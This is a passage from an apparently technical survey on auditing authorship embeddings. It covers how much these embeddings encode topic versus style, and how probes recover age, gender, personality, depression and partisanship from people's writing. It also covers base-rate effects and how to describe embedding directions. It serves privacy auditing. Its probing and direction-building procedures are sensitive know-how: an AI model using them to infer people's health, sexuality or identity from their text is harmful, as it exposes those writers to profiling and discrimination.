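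Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, made the degree of control into a number. They trained classifiers to recognise which translation of the Bible a passage came from, and defined the overlap as

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

Here S is the translation and C is the passage. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, and I(C; S) is the part that disappears once we know the passage. For two equally common translations, H(S) is 1 bit. If they supply entirely different passages, we can tell the translation from the passage, so I(C; S) is also 1 bit and α is 0. If they supply the same passages, I(C; S) is 0 and α is 1.

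A classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9% of the time on test data built in the same way. When both translations covered the same passages, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. The experiment compared translations rather than authors, but it shows that a high score on held-out data can come almost entirely from content.

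### Making style and content compete

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a harder test, STEL-or-Content, which checks whether a sentence's vector is nearer to that of a sentence in the same style than to that of one with the same meaning. For example, the vector for "gonna be late, sorry!!" should be nearer to that of "cant find my keys lol" than to that of "I apologise, but I shall arrive late". Guessing would be right half the time.

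RoBERTa, the base language model, was right 5% of the time. Training with random comparison texts raised this to 24%, and training with texts from the same conversation raised it to 42%, so even the best encoder placed the paraphrase nearer more than half the time. That encoder was right 69% of the time on formality but only 4% on contractions such as "didn't", so its independence from content was largely confined to one kind of style.

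Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, used artificial data to separate style from topic. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as active voice, long words or emojis. The sentences in each pair have nearly the same meaning, but only one has the feature. The model is trained to place an anchor sentence closer to a "positive" sentence than to a "negative" one. The positive shares the anchor's style feature but not its topic. The negative lacks the feature, and in half the cases it paraphrases the anchor, so matching by topic would select the wrong sentence. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

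On STEL-or-Content, LUAR scored 3%, the encoder of Wegmann and colleagues 22%, StyleDistance 29%, and a version of StyleDistance trained only on artificial pairs 31%. The 22% is lower than the 42% above mainly because Patel and colleagues give five features equal weight, while formality and simplicity dominate the original average. When Patel and colleagues removed the tested features and everything related to them from the artificial data, the encoder kept half of its gain over the untrained network, so the method partly carries over to styles that aren't on the list.

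StyleDistance's list of 40 features still depends on a judgment about what counts as style. It includes sarcasm, positive sentiment and self-focused language, which could equally be called content. StyleDistance is also much worse than LUAR at identifying authors. In the comparison by Yadav and colleagues described earlier, it put the right author in the top eight about half as often. Some of that gap must come from losing topic information, and some may come from missing personal style outside the 40 features, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

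### How far current encoders still lean on topic

The best recent evidence comes from Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark of 96 datasets on which they tested 40 models. One part asks whether two passages share an author, at three levels of difficulty. Topic is a useful clue at the easy level and no use at the hard one. These are AUCs again:

| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
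|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, trained on authorship across several kinds of site | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| LUAR, Reddit version | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| StyleDistance | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' encoder | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

STAR and LUAR lose most of their advantage over chance when topic no longer helps. The encoder trained within conversations loses less and scores highest, at a modest 0.66. This qualifies the earlier verdict on LUAR, which is certainly sensitive to style but seems to depend on topic as well for much of its success on ordinary benchmarks. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) likewise describes a single encoder as typically mixing style and topic, and proposes separate networks for style and content.

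Models can score well on benchmarks without topic control by encoding topic along with style. On AuthBench, the large multilingual test, Huang and colleagues got their best retrieval score from multilingual-e5-large, a model built to match texts by meaning. But in STEB, such models did consistently worse than most style encoders.

### Testing on an unseen genre

Another procedure tests whether the encoder can use known texts in one genre to recognise the same people in another. If the score doesn't fall, that is good evidence that the encoder captures something about each person's texts that carries over between genres. A drop is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have relied on topic, or the people may write differently in the new genre.

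Wang's survey includes a rare case where topic and genre can be separated. Twenty-one students each wrote on six topics in each of six genres. A classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, but only 82% of the time when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. In a harder experiment with fan fiction, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% when each author's test stories were set in a fictional world absent from that author's training stories.

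A data split labeled "cross-topic" may still contain topic cues. Wang cites a benchmark with that label on which a model using only content words reached an AUC of 0.95. Researchers should run a topic-only model on any such split before trusting it. If that model does well, the split hasn't removed topic.

### Which style features a vector can predict

The tests so far measure how much style a vector holds, but not which kind. Terreau, Gourru and Velcin (2020), in *Writing Style Author Embedding Evaluation*, computed 301 measures for each author, including letter and punctuation frequencies, function words, word length and readability. They trained a regression to predict each measure from the author's vector. Their data covered 664 authors from Project Gutenberg, 500 bloggers and 47 singers.

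The two methods designed for author embeddings made the largest errors. Simple averages of sentence vectors from two general-purpose encoders, one of them SBERT, did better on almost every group of measures. Both author methods are older than LUAR, so the result doesn't apply to contrastive encoders, but it shows that a vector built to represent authors doesn't necessarily capture their style.

All four kinds of vector also predicted which of ten topics was an author's main one, with 73% to 81% accuracy. A vector can encode a lot about both style and topic, so success on style measures is not evidence that topic is absent. Some style measures, such as how often a text names people or dates, are also closely related to content.

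In a follow-up, *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation* (2024), Terreau, Gourru and Velcin added a term to the training loss that pulls each document's vector towards its list of 300 style measures, with one coordinate for each measure. This is one of the few author embeddings whose coordinates have names, because the designers assigned them. A drawback is that the designers must choose by hand how much weight to give the style measures relative to identifying authors.

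### Style is a fact about groups too

Linguists disagree about whether writing style would be purely individual even if every trace of topic were removed. Yadav and colleagues describe two opposing positions. William Labov held that one person's language reflects the language of their community, while Richard Hudson treated individual languages as primary and community varieties as groupings of them. Wang's survey adds Jack Grieve's argument that stylometry mostly detects small differences of register, meaning language fitted to a situation. In his example, the usual word counts separate two columnists at the same newspaper because one tends to narrate and the other to explain.

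An audit doesn't have to settle this, because on any of these views wording carries information about dialect, schooling and community. Wegmann and colleagues expect encoders like theirs to learn habits shared by people of similar age or education, or by members of one subreddit. STEB offers some evidence. On its three dialect datasets, StyleDistance, which was trained to ignore topic, scored 56.9 out of 100, while the Reddit version of LUAR scored 44.3. On the demographic datasets, StyleDistance was only slightly behind, with 33.7 to LUAR's 35.5. These scores combine different measures and come from few datasets, but they don't support the idea that removing topic makes a vector safe.

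The effects of genre can also be mistaken for traits of the author. Wang's survey describes a study of weblogs in which diary entries used more first-person forms than entries commenting on outside material. This difference in genre explained patterns that a researcher might otherwise have attributed to the writers' gender.

What people write about also reveals something about them. Wegmann and colleagues note that if "my husband" and "my wife" both appear in a conversation, the same person is very unlikely to have written both. In a study of style, these phrases are content that the controls failed to remove, but they may also disclose the writer's sexuality.

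How to treat topic therefore depends on the question. Suppose a probe predicts diabetes from author vectors, but fails once the comparison people write about the same subjects. A researcher who wants to know whether diabetes changes how people write has no evidence that it does. For a privacy auditor, the probe still reveals a leak, because anyone who holds the vectors can make the same prediction, even if it rests on subject matter. The controlled result also helps the auditor, because it suggests that the prediction depends on what people chose to mention, that it may wrongly pick out nurses and relatives who discuss the illness, and that recomputing a person's vector without posts about the illness could remove much of the leak. Deleting those posts would offer much less protection if the probe had still worked under the control.

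## Testing for age, gender, personality and mental health

Probing author embeddings for a personal attribute requires people whose attribute is already known. Fitting the probe takes minutes, but choosing the people and working out what a high score means take most of the work. Even a sound result shows only that the attribute can be decoded from the embeddings, not that the model uses it.

### How to run a probe

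1. Collect labels for at least a few hundred people, and record where each label came from.
2. Divide the people, not their posts, into a training group and a test group.
3. Compute one vector per person with the encoder frozen, so that the labels can't change it.
4. Fit a simple probe to the training group.
5. Score the probe on the test group and compare the score with several baselines.

For a yes-or-no attribute the usual probe is logistic regression:

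p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·u + b)))

Here u is the person's vector, w is a list of weights, b is an offset and p is the estimated probability that the person has the attribute. The probe ranks people by their position along the direction w defines. For a quantity such as age, ridge regression uses w·u + b directly as the prediction.

Both methods penalise large weights because a vector has enough coordinates to fit almost any set of labels. With 512 coordinates and 400 people, some choice of weights will nearly always separate the training group perfectly, even if the labels are random, so researchers should judge the weights only by their score on new people.

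Keeping all of a person's posts in either the training set or the test set matters even more here than in most machine learning, because an author encoder places one person's posts close together. If a woman has posts in both sets, the probe can label her test post correctly because it lies near her training post, even if the embeddings don't encode gender.

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a careful testing procedure, which its researchers used to look for authorship information inside language models. They ran ten rounds, each holding out whole groups of texts from the same source, and chose the strength of the penalty using a further split inside the training portion. As a shortcut, they standardised and rotated the vectors before making that inner split. Repeating the analysis without this shortcut changed the distance between the two groups' scores by an average of −0.03 standard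 deviations. For individual models the change ranged from −0.20 to +0.12, which could matter for an attribute that is barely detectable.

### What the score has to beat

A classifier should at least do better than always guessing the largest group. If 70% of a forum's members are men, answering "man" every time is right 70% of the time. To account for this, researchers can balance the groups or report the AUC, for which chance is 0.5 whatever the group sizes. In STEB, Rivera Soto and colleagues probe for linguistic features by dividing each feature into five balanced bins, so guessing scores 20%. LUAR reaches 53% on average, and RoBERTa-base, which has no authorship training, reaches 61%.

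A topic-only baseline, which gives the probe only the proportion of each person's writing on each topic, is harder to beat. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) shows why this baseline is necessary. In a fine-tuned LUAR, distances between authors correlated fairly strongly with differences in their topics, though more strongly with differences in style. If topics alone predict an attribute with an AUC of 0.78 and the vectors reach 0.80, the vectors may contain little about the attribute beyond subject matter. A third probe that gets both topics and vectors can check whether the vectors add anything.

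The last control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. The score should drop to chance, and if it doesn't, information is leaking from the test group into the training. Shuffling only within each forum is often more useful. Suppose two forums are the same size, and one is 80% women and the other 20%. A probe that detects only the forum is right 80% of the time. Its score falls to 50% if we shuffle the labels across everybody, but stays at about 80% if we shuffle within each forum, because both forums keep their proportions. If a probe scored 82% with the real labels, only about two points could then be credited to anything other than the forum.

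### Age, gender and occupation

In *PART*, Huertas-Tato, Martín and colleagues (2022) trained a contrastive encoder on books, emails and blogs. The blog collection lists each writer's age, gender and occupation, so the researchers could compare these with the encoder's 1,024 coordinates. Many coordinates correlated with gender, mostly at about 0.3 and occasionally as strongly as −0.5. Correlations with occupation ranged from −0.3 to 0.2 and were strongest for students, the largest group.

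A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, but a probe can combine hundreds of coordinates that each correlate weakly with an attribute, so we can't infer from these figures how well a probe would do. Huertas-Tato and colleagues also didn't separate the attributes from topic, so the correlations may partly reflect what people write about, such as students writing about exams.

Their result for age looks more impressive, partly because it shows averages rather than individuals. They averaged the vectors of all bloggers of the same age and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The averages formed three clusters, for teenagers, people in their twenties and older people, and the teenage years were in the right order except that 16 and 17 were swapped. The collection has hardly any bloggers between these age bands, so the gaps between the clusters partly reflect gaps in the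 data. Averaging also hides how much individuals overlap. If two ages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation along some direction, averages over 1,000 people at each age will separate cleanly, but the best cut-off would classify only 54% of individuals correctly.

STEB roughly compares encoders by measuring whether texts with the same label lie close together. It has no probes for demographic attributes. On its main set of demographic data, STAR scored 41.0 out of 100. DeBERTa-v3-large scored 35.4, about the same as LUAR, even though it is a language model without authorship training, so an encoder evidently doesn't need that training to group people this well. A probe could still do well on an encoder with a low score, because texts cluster by whatever differs most between them, and age may be a smaller difference than subject or genre.

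The most accurate age predictions come from Facebook posts and HaRT, the language model with a running user state. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, built it to process a person's posts in order of time, in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and to update the user state after each block:

Uᵢ = tanh(W₁Uᵢ₋₁ + W₂Hᵢ)

Hᵢ stands for the hidden states that a late layer computes for block i, Uᵢ₋₁ is the state after the previous block, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. An early layer uses the previous state to calculate which words should influence one another, so what somebody wrote last month can affect how the model processes today's post. HaRT was pretrained only to predict the next word, using text from about 100,000 people. A person's vector is the average of their states over all blocks.

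HaRT's age estimates had a correlation of 0.868 with the ages that 5,000 Facebook users reported. If ages in a group have a standard deviation of ten years, this correlation leaves a typical error of about five years. The researchers trained the part of HaRT that computes the user state on the ages of more than 50,000 people, instead of keeping it frozen. The correlation therefore measures how well a network can learn age from posts, not how much age information the vectors contained before that training.

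A system with frozen RoBERTa vectors, cited for comparison, comes closer to a real probe. It reached 0.795 with 10,000 training users, so age can be decoded to a considerable degree from ordinary language-model vectors. A weighted list of words, with no neural network, reached 0.831, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the frozen system, which had less training data than HaRT.

### Personality and mood

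The same study tested one personality trait, openness to new ideas, against questionnaire scores. The correlation was 0.619 for HaRT, 0.521 for a GPT-2 trained on the same posts, and 0.511 for the frozen RoBERTa system. All three correlations are "disattenuated", which means researchers divided the measured correlation by a factor for the unreliability of the measurement. For example, if the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81, a measured 0.50 is divided by the square root of 0.81, or 0.9, and becomes 0.56. This correction is reasonable for estimating how writing relates to the underlying trait, but it overstates how well the model predicts a person's actual score.

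In their 2025 comparison of hidden states, Soni and colleagues did keep the vectors frozen. They fitted ridge regressions in ten rounds, with nobody in both the training and the test group. One dataset had 10,090 short essays by 120 American service workers, who described how they were feeling and rated their mood from negative to positive (valence) and their energy from low to high (arousal). The other had 1,837 essays in which 180 people reacted to news stories and reported their empathy and distress. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported averages for each person:

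| Vector | Valence | Arousal | Empathy | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last token | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, average over tokens | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa, average over tokens | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| HaRT, average over tokens | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HaRT, user state | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The method of extracting a vector can matter more than the choice of model. Averaging over GPT-2's tokens gives 0.68 for distress, while the last token alone would suggest that the model has little information about it. HaRT's user state may do badly here because pretraining optimizes it to help predict words, which it can do without keeping mood in a form that a linear probe can recover.

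The correlation for arousal is weak, at 0.18. With 120 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.35, so GPT-2's vectors may contain almost no information about arousal. The high figures for valence come from text in which the workers described how they felt, and a vector that preserves the meaning of "I had an awful week" will predict a low mood rating. It's much less certain that the same probe would work on their emails about shift changes.

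### Depression and post-traumatic stress

In 2017, Amir and colleagues tested user vectors on Twitter accounts whose owners had publicly stated a diagnosis, 327 with depression and 246 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each had a matched control user of similar age and the same gender, so a probe could not succeed merely by detecting age or gender. Each account had up to 3,000 tweets. The researchers dropped accounts with fewer than 100 tweets, which left 1,094 users.

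They first tested the embeddings without a probe, by ranking all the other users by cosine similarity to each user and checking whether people in the same category ranked higher. The AUC was 0.57 for user2vec and one of the two alternative methods, and 0.59 for the other, which is only slightly better than chance. Two bell curves with an AUC of 0.57 have centres only a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

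Amir and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish users with depression, users with PTSD and controls. A logistic regression on plain word counts did better than those on user vectors, topics or word clusters. They explain that people with these conditions often talk about them, which word counts pick up easily. So for mental health, as for age, word counts are a strong baseline. Anyone who claims that a vector reveals something hidden should run the same probe on word counts from the same texts. If the word counts do better, the vector has lost some of the information, and someone with the original posts can learn more than someone with only the vectors.

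One more classifier beat the word counts. It multiplies the 400-coordinate user vector by a learned matrix to get between 10 and 25 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and classifies the result. The original vectors stayed fixed throughout, so they already contained the information this classifier used, which the logistic regression had failed to extract. The shorter vectors also separated patients from controls much better in the similarity test, but their training had used the diagnoses, so that improvement is not evidence about how the original space arranges people.

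The labels also limit the result, because people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter are probably more open about their health than most patients, and a probe can learn openness instead of illness. The controls are users who made no such statement. Amir and colleagues cite an estimate that 9% of American adults meet the criteria for depression at any given time. If that rate held for the 573 controls they started with, about 50 of them had depression and were mislabeled.

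### When a forum stands in for a trait

Because labels are scarce, researchers often use the communities where people post as a substitute. In the largest such study, by Rocca and Yarkoni (2022), a Reddit encoder reached an accuracy of 0.93 with up to ten posts in the anchor, compared with 0.74 before training.

They also checked how far this depends on people returning to the same subreddits:

| Posts in the anchor | Further post from a subreddit in the anchor | Before training | After training |
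|---|---|---|---|
| one | no | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| one | yes | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| up to ten | no | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| up to ten | yes | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The encoder's accuracy was 0.91 with no shared subreddit, so it doesn't just recognise communities. It could still be recognising interests. A football fan may post in one subreddit about a club and in another about betting, while the wrong answer always came from a random user who probably cared about neither.

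To see what the encoder had learned, Rocca and Yarkoni compared its attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to another token's vector, before and after training. They averaged the weights for each word over 10,000 posts. In the version trained on single posts, the words with the largest increases included "husband", "boyfriend", "bride", "nephew" and "abortion". In the ten-post version, they included "suicidal", "worthless", "abusive" and "gambling". Rocca and Yarkoni suggest that the first version attends to demographic cues and the second to signs of personality and mental health.

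The full lists are less convincing. The first also includes "dashboard", "wireless" and "linear", and the second includes "sponge", "tents" and "brass". The lists have only five tokens in common, and "karma" is among the largest increases in one version and the largest decreases in the other. The paper also describes the weights as running from the word to the summary token. In the usual terminology, that would measure the summary's influence on the word, but the analysis needs the word's influence on the summary. Rocca and Yarkoni call the interpretation qualitative and say that someone should test it on labelled data.

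Rocca and Yarkoni used probes to predict whether people had posted in particular subreddits. For each of the 30 most popular subreddits, they took users who had posted there at least once and an equal number who never had, and trained a classifier on up to ten of each person's posts from other subreddits. The trained encoder beat the untrained network and the word-based baselines on all 30. The gains were larger when the classifier had one post than when it had ten, perhaps because ten posts are more likely to include one on a related subject. The gains also varied a lot between subreddits. They were large for communities for teenagers, jokes and relationship advice, but they were also moderate to large for forums about particular video games, which Rocca and Yarkoni take as a possible sign of overfitting to Reddit.

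None of these tasks involves a label for age, gender or health. A person who has posted once in a forum for teenagers may be a teenager, a parent or a teacher. The probe data came from the same database as the encoder's training data, so many of the test users probably appeared in both. The experiment supports the claim that the vectors contain something about people that carries over between communities, but it provides little evidence about which attributes that includes.

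### Who gets mistaken for whom

Researchers can also look for group traits by studying an attribution system's mistakes. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) selected Reddit users who state their gender, year of birth or native language in their flair, a short tag beside the username. They didn't infer a person's generation from the forum, since anyone can comment in a forum for another generation. They trained classifiers to choose the author of a comment from 4, 8 or 16 suspects, using about 5,000 words from each suspect.

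When the true author was among the suspects, accuracy stayed about the same whatever the suspects' demographic mix, and no group's comments were misattributed significantly more often than another's. Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author, so that every answer was wrong, and counted how often the classifier chose someone from the true author's group. With equal numbers of suspects from both groups, a classifier whose choices were unrelated to the attribute would do so half the time.

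Comments by women were attributed to other women more often than to men, and comments by men to other men, regardless of the number of suspects, though the evidence was weaker with 16. Comments by people born around 1970 and around 2001 showed a clear tendency to be attributed to others of the same generation when there were 16 suspects, but the tendency was weak or absent with 4. Comments by non-native speakers of English were attributed disproportionately to other non-native speakers in all the tests. For native speakers, the result depended on the setup.

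The two findings are consistent. A comment misattributed in the ordinary test tends to be one in which the author departs from their usual style, so the error is weak evidence of whom they usually resemble. When the author is removed from the list of candidates, the system also misattributes typical comments, and these errors reflect the author's resemblance to others in the group. When moderators use attribution to find banned users under new names, the real author is often not on the list, and the innocent person the system picks is then more likely to share the author's gender or generation.

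However, Wyss and Overdorf used logistic regression on hand-built features, a reduced version of an established set called writeprints. Their result is evidence of group structure in how people write, not in learned vectors. An encoder trained on similar comments could easily pick up the same structure, but showing this would require repeating the experiment with an encoder. Wyss and Overdorf also did not match the comments by topic, so some of the similarity between women may come from what they were discussing. Statistical significance also does not measure how large a tendency is.

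### Why a probe may fail on other people

A probe learns how vectors relate to labels in one population. Wyss and Overdorf note that classifiers for age and gender generally overfit the kind of text they were trained on. Rocca and Yarkoni expect their encoder to emphasise traits that distinguish Reddit users, such as a taste for video games, over traits that matter elsewhere. A probe for age could learn on Reddit that mentions of certain games indicate a teenager, and fail on a mailing list where nobody mentions games.

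The way researchers select people can hide this. The Reddit users in the study by Wyss and Overdorf had each written at least 6,280 words of English in long comments, and most of the non-native speakers reported a high level of English. The results may not apply to a beginner who posts two lines a week. To test for transfer, researchers can fit the probe on one site and score it, without refitting, on labelled people from another. The labels on both sites must mean the same thing, and flairs often don't. The gender flairs came from nine subreddits with different conventions, and Wyss and Overdorf point out that some users may have meant their sex and others their gender.

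### What a failed probe rules out

If a probe stays at chance, the result applies only to that probe, that way of extracting the vector, and that set of people, so the embedding may still contain the attribute.

An embedding may encode the attribute in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose some people with an illness write far more about themselves than others do, and some write far less. Along the direction for self-reference, the patients score −1 or +1 and everyone else scores 0. No weight on that score will rank all the patients above everyone else, but a probe that squares the score separates the two groups perfectly. In the Twitter study on depression, the more flexible classifier used information that the logistic regression had missed. In the study of moods, averaging over tokens worked where using only the last token had not.

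Small samples are the more common problem. If a probe correctly classifies 50 of 100 test people from two equal groups, the 95% margin is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so a true accuracy of 60% is possible. An honest report of a negative result includes that margin, the probes tried, and evidence that the same procedure can detect an attribute the vectors are known to encode. Even then, a later researcher with more labels may find the attribute that was missed.

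### From a probe's score to one person

Most studies test probes on groups of roughly equal size, while most sensitive attributes are rare. Suppose a probe for an illness has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the people who have the illness, and a specificity of 80%, so it correctly clears 80% of those who don't. That would be a strong probe, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.88 if the scores form two bell curves of equal width. Now apply it to 1,000 people, of whom 5% have the illness:

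| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 people whom the probe flags, 40 have the illness, which is 17%. On a test set with equal groups, the same probe would have been right about 80% of those it flagged. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

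where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and r the share of people with the attribute. To make half of the flags correct at the same sensitivity, the probe would need a specificity of about 96%. The overall accuracy is misleading too. The probe is right about 800 of the 1,000 people, and somebody who declared everyone healthy would be right about 950.

A flag raises the probability from 5% to 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.3%. An insurer or employer might find this information useful, which is one reason to treat such a probe as a privacy risk even though most of its flags are wrong.

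The probe's errors are less of a problem when estimating rates for whole populations, which was Amir and colleagues' aim. The probe flags 23% of the group, far above the true 5%, but someone who knows both error rates can correct for them: (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.05. This works only if the error rates are the same in the new population. If the specificity there is 78% instead of 80%, the probe flags 24.9% and the same correction gives 8.2%, which is more than one and a half times the true rate.

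## Describing what an embedding holds in words

A probe can only find an attribute that somebody has thought of and collected labels for. Other methods need fewer examples or none. With a handful of contrasting examples, an auditor can find a direction in the embedding space and rank all the authors along it. Without any examples, a language model can describe what the authors in one part of the space have in common, or a sparse autoencoder can break the vectors into features for someone to name afterwards. The less the auditor supplies, the harder the resulting description is to check.

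### Directions from contrasting examples

Suppose someone wants to rank authors by formality but has no formality labels. Examples are enough to build a direction:

1. Collect two sets of texts, one formal and one informal, that are otherwise as alike as possible.
2. Compute each text's vector with the encoder under study, and average each set.
3. Subtract the informal average from the formal one to get the direction.
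4. Score each author by the dot product of their vector with the direction.
5. Check the ranking on texts or people that played no part in the first step.

The matching in the first step matters most. Suppose an encoder has two coordinates and puts an informal text about sailing at (0.2, 0.9) and a formal version of it at (0.6, 0.8). It puts a text about cooking at (0.1, 0.2) when informal and (0.5, 0.3) when formal. The two differences are (0.4, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.1), and their average is (0.4, 0). Along this direction, texts about sailing and cooking score about the same when equally formal. If the only formal example were about sailing and the only informal one about cooking, the difference would be (0.5, 0.6). An informal text about sailing would then score 0.64, higher than the 0.43 for a formal text about cooking.

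The examples can be as short as "doctor" and "medical practitioner". In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) start from five pairs of words for each style, such as "test" and "verify" for formality or "work" and "employment" for complexity. A few pairs also differ in meaning ("winner" and "recipient", another formality pair, aren't really synonyms), so Erk and Apidianaki adjust the directions with human ratings of more than 1,000 words per style. Rare words tend to be more formal and more complex than common ones, so it's worth checking that a direction ranks texts better than word frequency does.

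A direction exists only in the space of the encoder that computed the vectors, so an auditor has to run the examples through that same author encoder. Sentences or short paragraphs are safer examples than single words, which look nothing like the encoder's training data. The artificial sentence pairs used to train StyleDistance could serve as ready-made examples.

For traits such as age, nobody can write the same text twice with only the trait changed, so the two sets have to consist of different people, which takes many more examples. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and spread fairly evenly over all directions, and the true averages of two groups are 0.2 apart. With ten people in each group, chance adds a difference of about √(2/10), or 0.45, and the estimated direction between the groups has a cosine of only about 0.41 with the true one. With 200 people in each group, chance adds about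 0.1 and the cosine is about 0.89.

### Age, gender and partisanship on Reddit

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, used contrasting examples to build directions for age, gender and US partisanship. Their vectors represent communities, not people, and are not based on the text of any post. They applied an algorithm for learning word vectors, treating communities as words and users as the surrounding context, so communities get similar vectors if similar people comment in them. They used 5.1 billion comments to learn a vector of 150 numbers for each of 10,006 communities.

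For gender, they began with the difference between the vectors of r/AskWomen and r/AskMen, two question-and-answer forums. That difference could reflect oddities of the two forums, so they looked for similar pairs. They paired every community with each of its ten nearest neighbours, which gave about 100,000 pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction of the original one. They added the nine highest-ranked pairs with no community in common to the original pair and averaged the ten differences to get the gender direction. A community's score is proportional to its average similarity to one side of the pairs minus its average similarity to the other.

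The scores agree well with outside facts about the communities. For occupation forums, the gender score correlated at 0.89 with the percentage of women in the occupation, according to a national survey. University forums scored younger than the forums for their cities. For city forums, the partisan score correlated less strongly with the 2016 presidential vote, at about 0.4.

Waller and Anderson also rebuilt each direction from a different starting pair. The old and new scores correlated at 0.90 for age and 0.86 for gender but only 0.55 for partisanship. The second partisan pair used r/The_Donald in place of r/Conservative, and Donald Trump's online supporters behaved differently from traditional Republicans. Someone who built only one of the two directions would have labelled it "partisanship" without noticing that the starting pair determined which kind of partisanship it measured. Researchers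 who report a direction should also build it from a second pair, which takes little extra work.

A community can also score near one end of a direction without being about the subject that direction measures. Both r/progressive and r/LesbianGamers are on the left of the partisan direction, at 4.0 and 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, but only r/progressive is about politics. To tell such cases apart, Waller and Anderson built a second direction from the sums of the pairs instead of their differences. It measures how close a community is to both sides at once, and r/progressive scored 4.4 on it while r/LesbianGamers scored −1.2. The same method should work for author embeddings, where it could distinguish people who write about politics from people who only resemble them.

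The directions are also correlated with each other. Communities with older members leaned left (age and partisanship had a correlation of −0.37), whereas older Americans were more likely to vote Republican in 2016. A high score for one trait can therefore come partly from another, and the correlation between them may be the opposite of what an auditor would expect.

Waller and Anderson stress that the scores measure social associations, not the characteristics of individuals, and their validation doesn't test the scores on individuals. They chose membership over text because they consider language a relatively weak guide to who belongs to a community. An auditor who builds an age direction from authors in r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups would be using a different kind of vector to answer a different question, and would have to test the result on people whose age is known.

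This method suits an auditor who can name the trait and find matched examples but has few labels. With several hundred labelled people, a probe usually works better because, unlike plain subtraction, it can discount coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

### Describing a region of similar authors

If nobody knows which traits to look for, the auditor can start from groups of authors whom the encoder places close together and ask what they share. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* applies this to LUAR and to a version of LUAR with further training. Milad Alshomary, Narutatsu Ri and colleagues had 15,822 posts by 4,142 authors from discussion sites on board games, do-it-yourself projects, literature, science and world news. They

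1. averaged each author's document vectors and grouped the authors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters without needing to know their number;
2. had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, list the style attributes of every post, from word forms up to the organisation of the whole text;
3. had a second model shorten the lists, and then merged attributes that meant nearly the same, which left 1,470 style features ranging from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations";
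4. counted how often each feature occurred in a cluster's posts and divided by its frequency in the whole collection.

If 30% of a cluster's posts contain rhetorical questions, compared with 10% of all posts, the feature scores 3 for that cluster. To describe a new text, the system finds the nearest cluster centres and lists their most characteristic features.

The team first tested whether the cluster centres work as landmarks. They replaced each new document's vector with its similarities to all the centres, compared pairs of documents using only those numbers, and correlated the results with the original model's scores. For comparison, they also used random points and the average vectors of texts with style features from two existing lists:

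| Landmarks | Correlation, LUAR | Correlation, further-trained LUAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| xSLUE, 18 style features | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| LISA, 57 style features | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Cluster centres | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.79 is clearly the best of these, though it leaves 38% of the variation in the scores unexplained. The further-trained model's equal error rate also rose from 2% to 6% when it had only the landmarks. But the calculation doesn't use the words, so the correlation would still be 0.79 if somebody shuffled the 1,470 features among the clusters at random. It is evidence that the clusters preserve much of what the encoder measures, but not that their descriptions are right.

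The evidence for the descriptions comes from human ratings. For each of 40 new documents, three annotators saw five features from the nearest cluster mixed with five from the most distant one. They rated each feature from 1 (applies nowhere in the text) to 3 (applies often). The nearest cluster's features averaged 2.41, compared with 2.10 for the most distant cluster's. The nearest cluster's features had the higher average in 72% of the documents.

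That result is modest, because with 40 documents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 86%, and random guessing would give about 50%. The distant cluster's features should hardly apply, yet annotators typically found them somewhere in the text. Features like "style is declarative" fit almost any text, so a description can seem accurate without distinguishing the author from other people. The annotators also agreed with each other only fairly well.

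In a second study, four people tried to pick which of three documents shared an author with a given text, with or without the system's descriptions. On texts the model got right, their average accuracy was 57% without the descriptions and 77% with them. These averages seem to come from only six or seven texts per person in each condition. On the remaining fifth of the texts, which the model got wrong, they also failed, with or without the descriptions.

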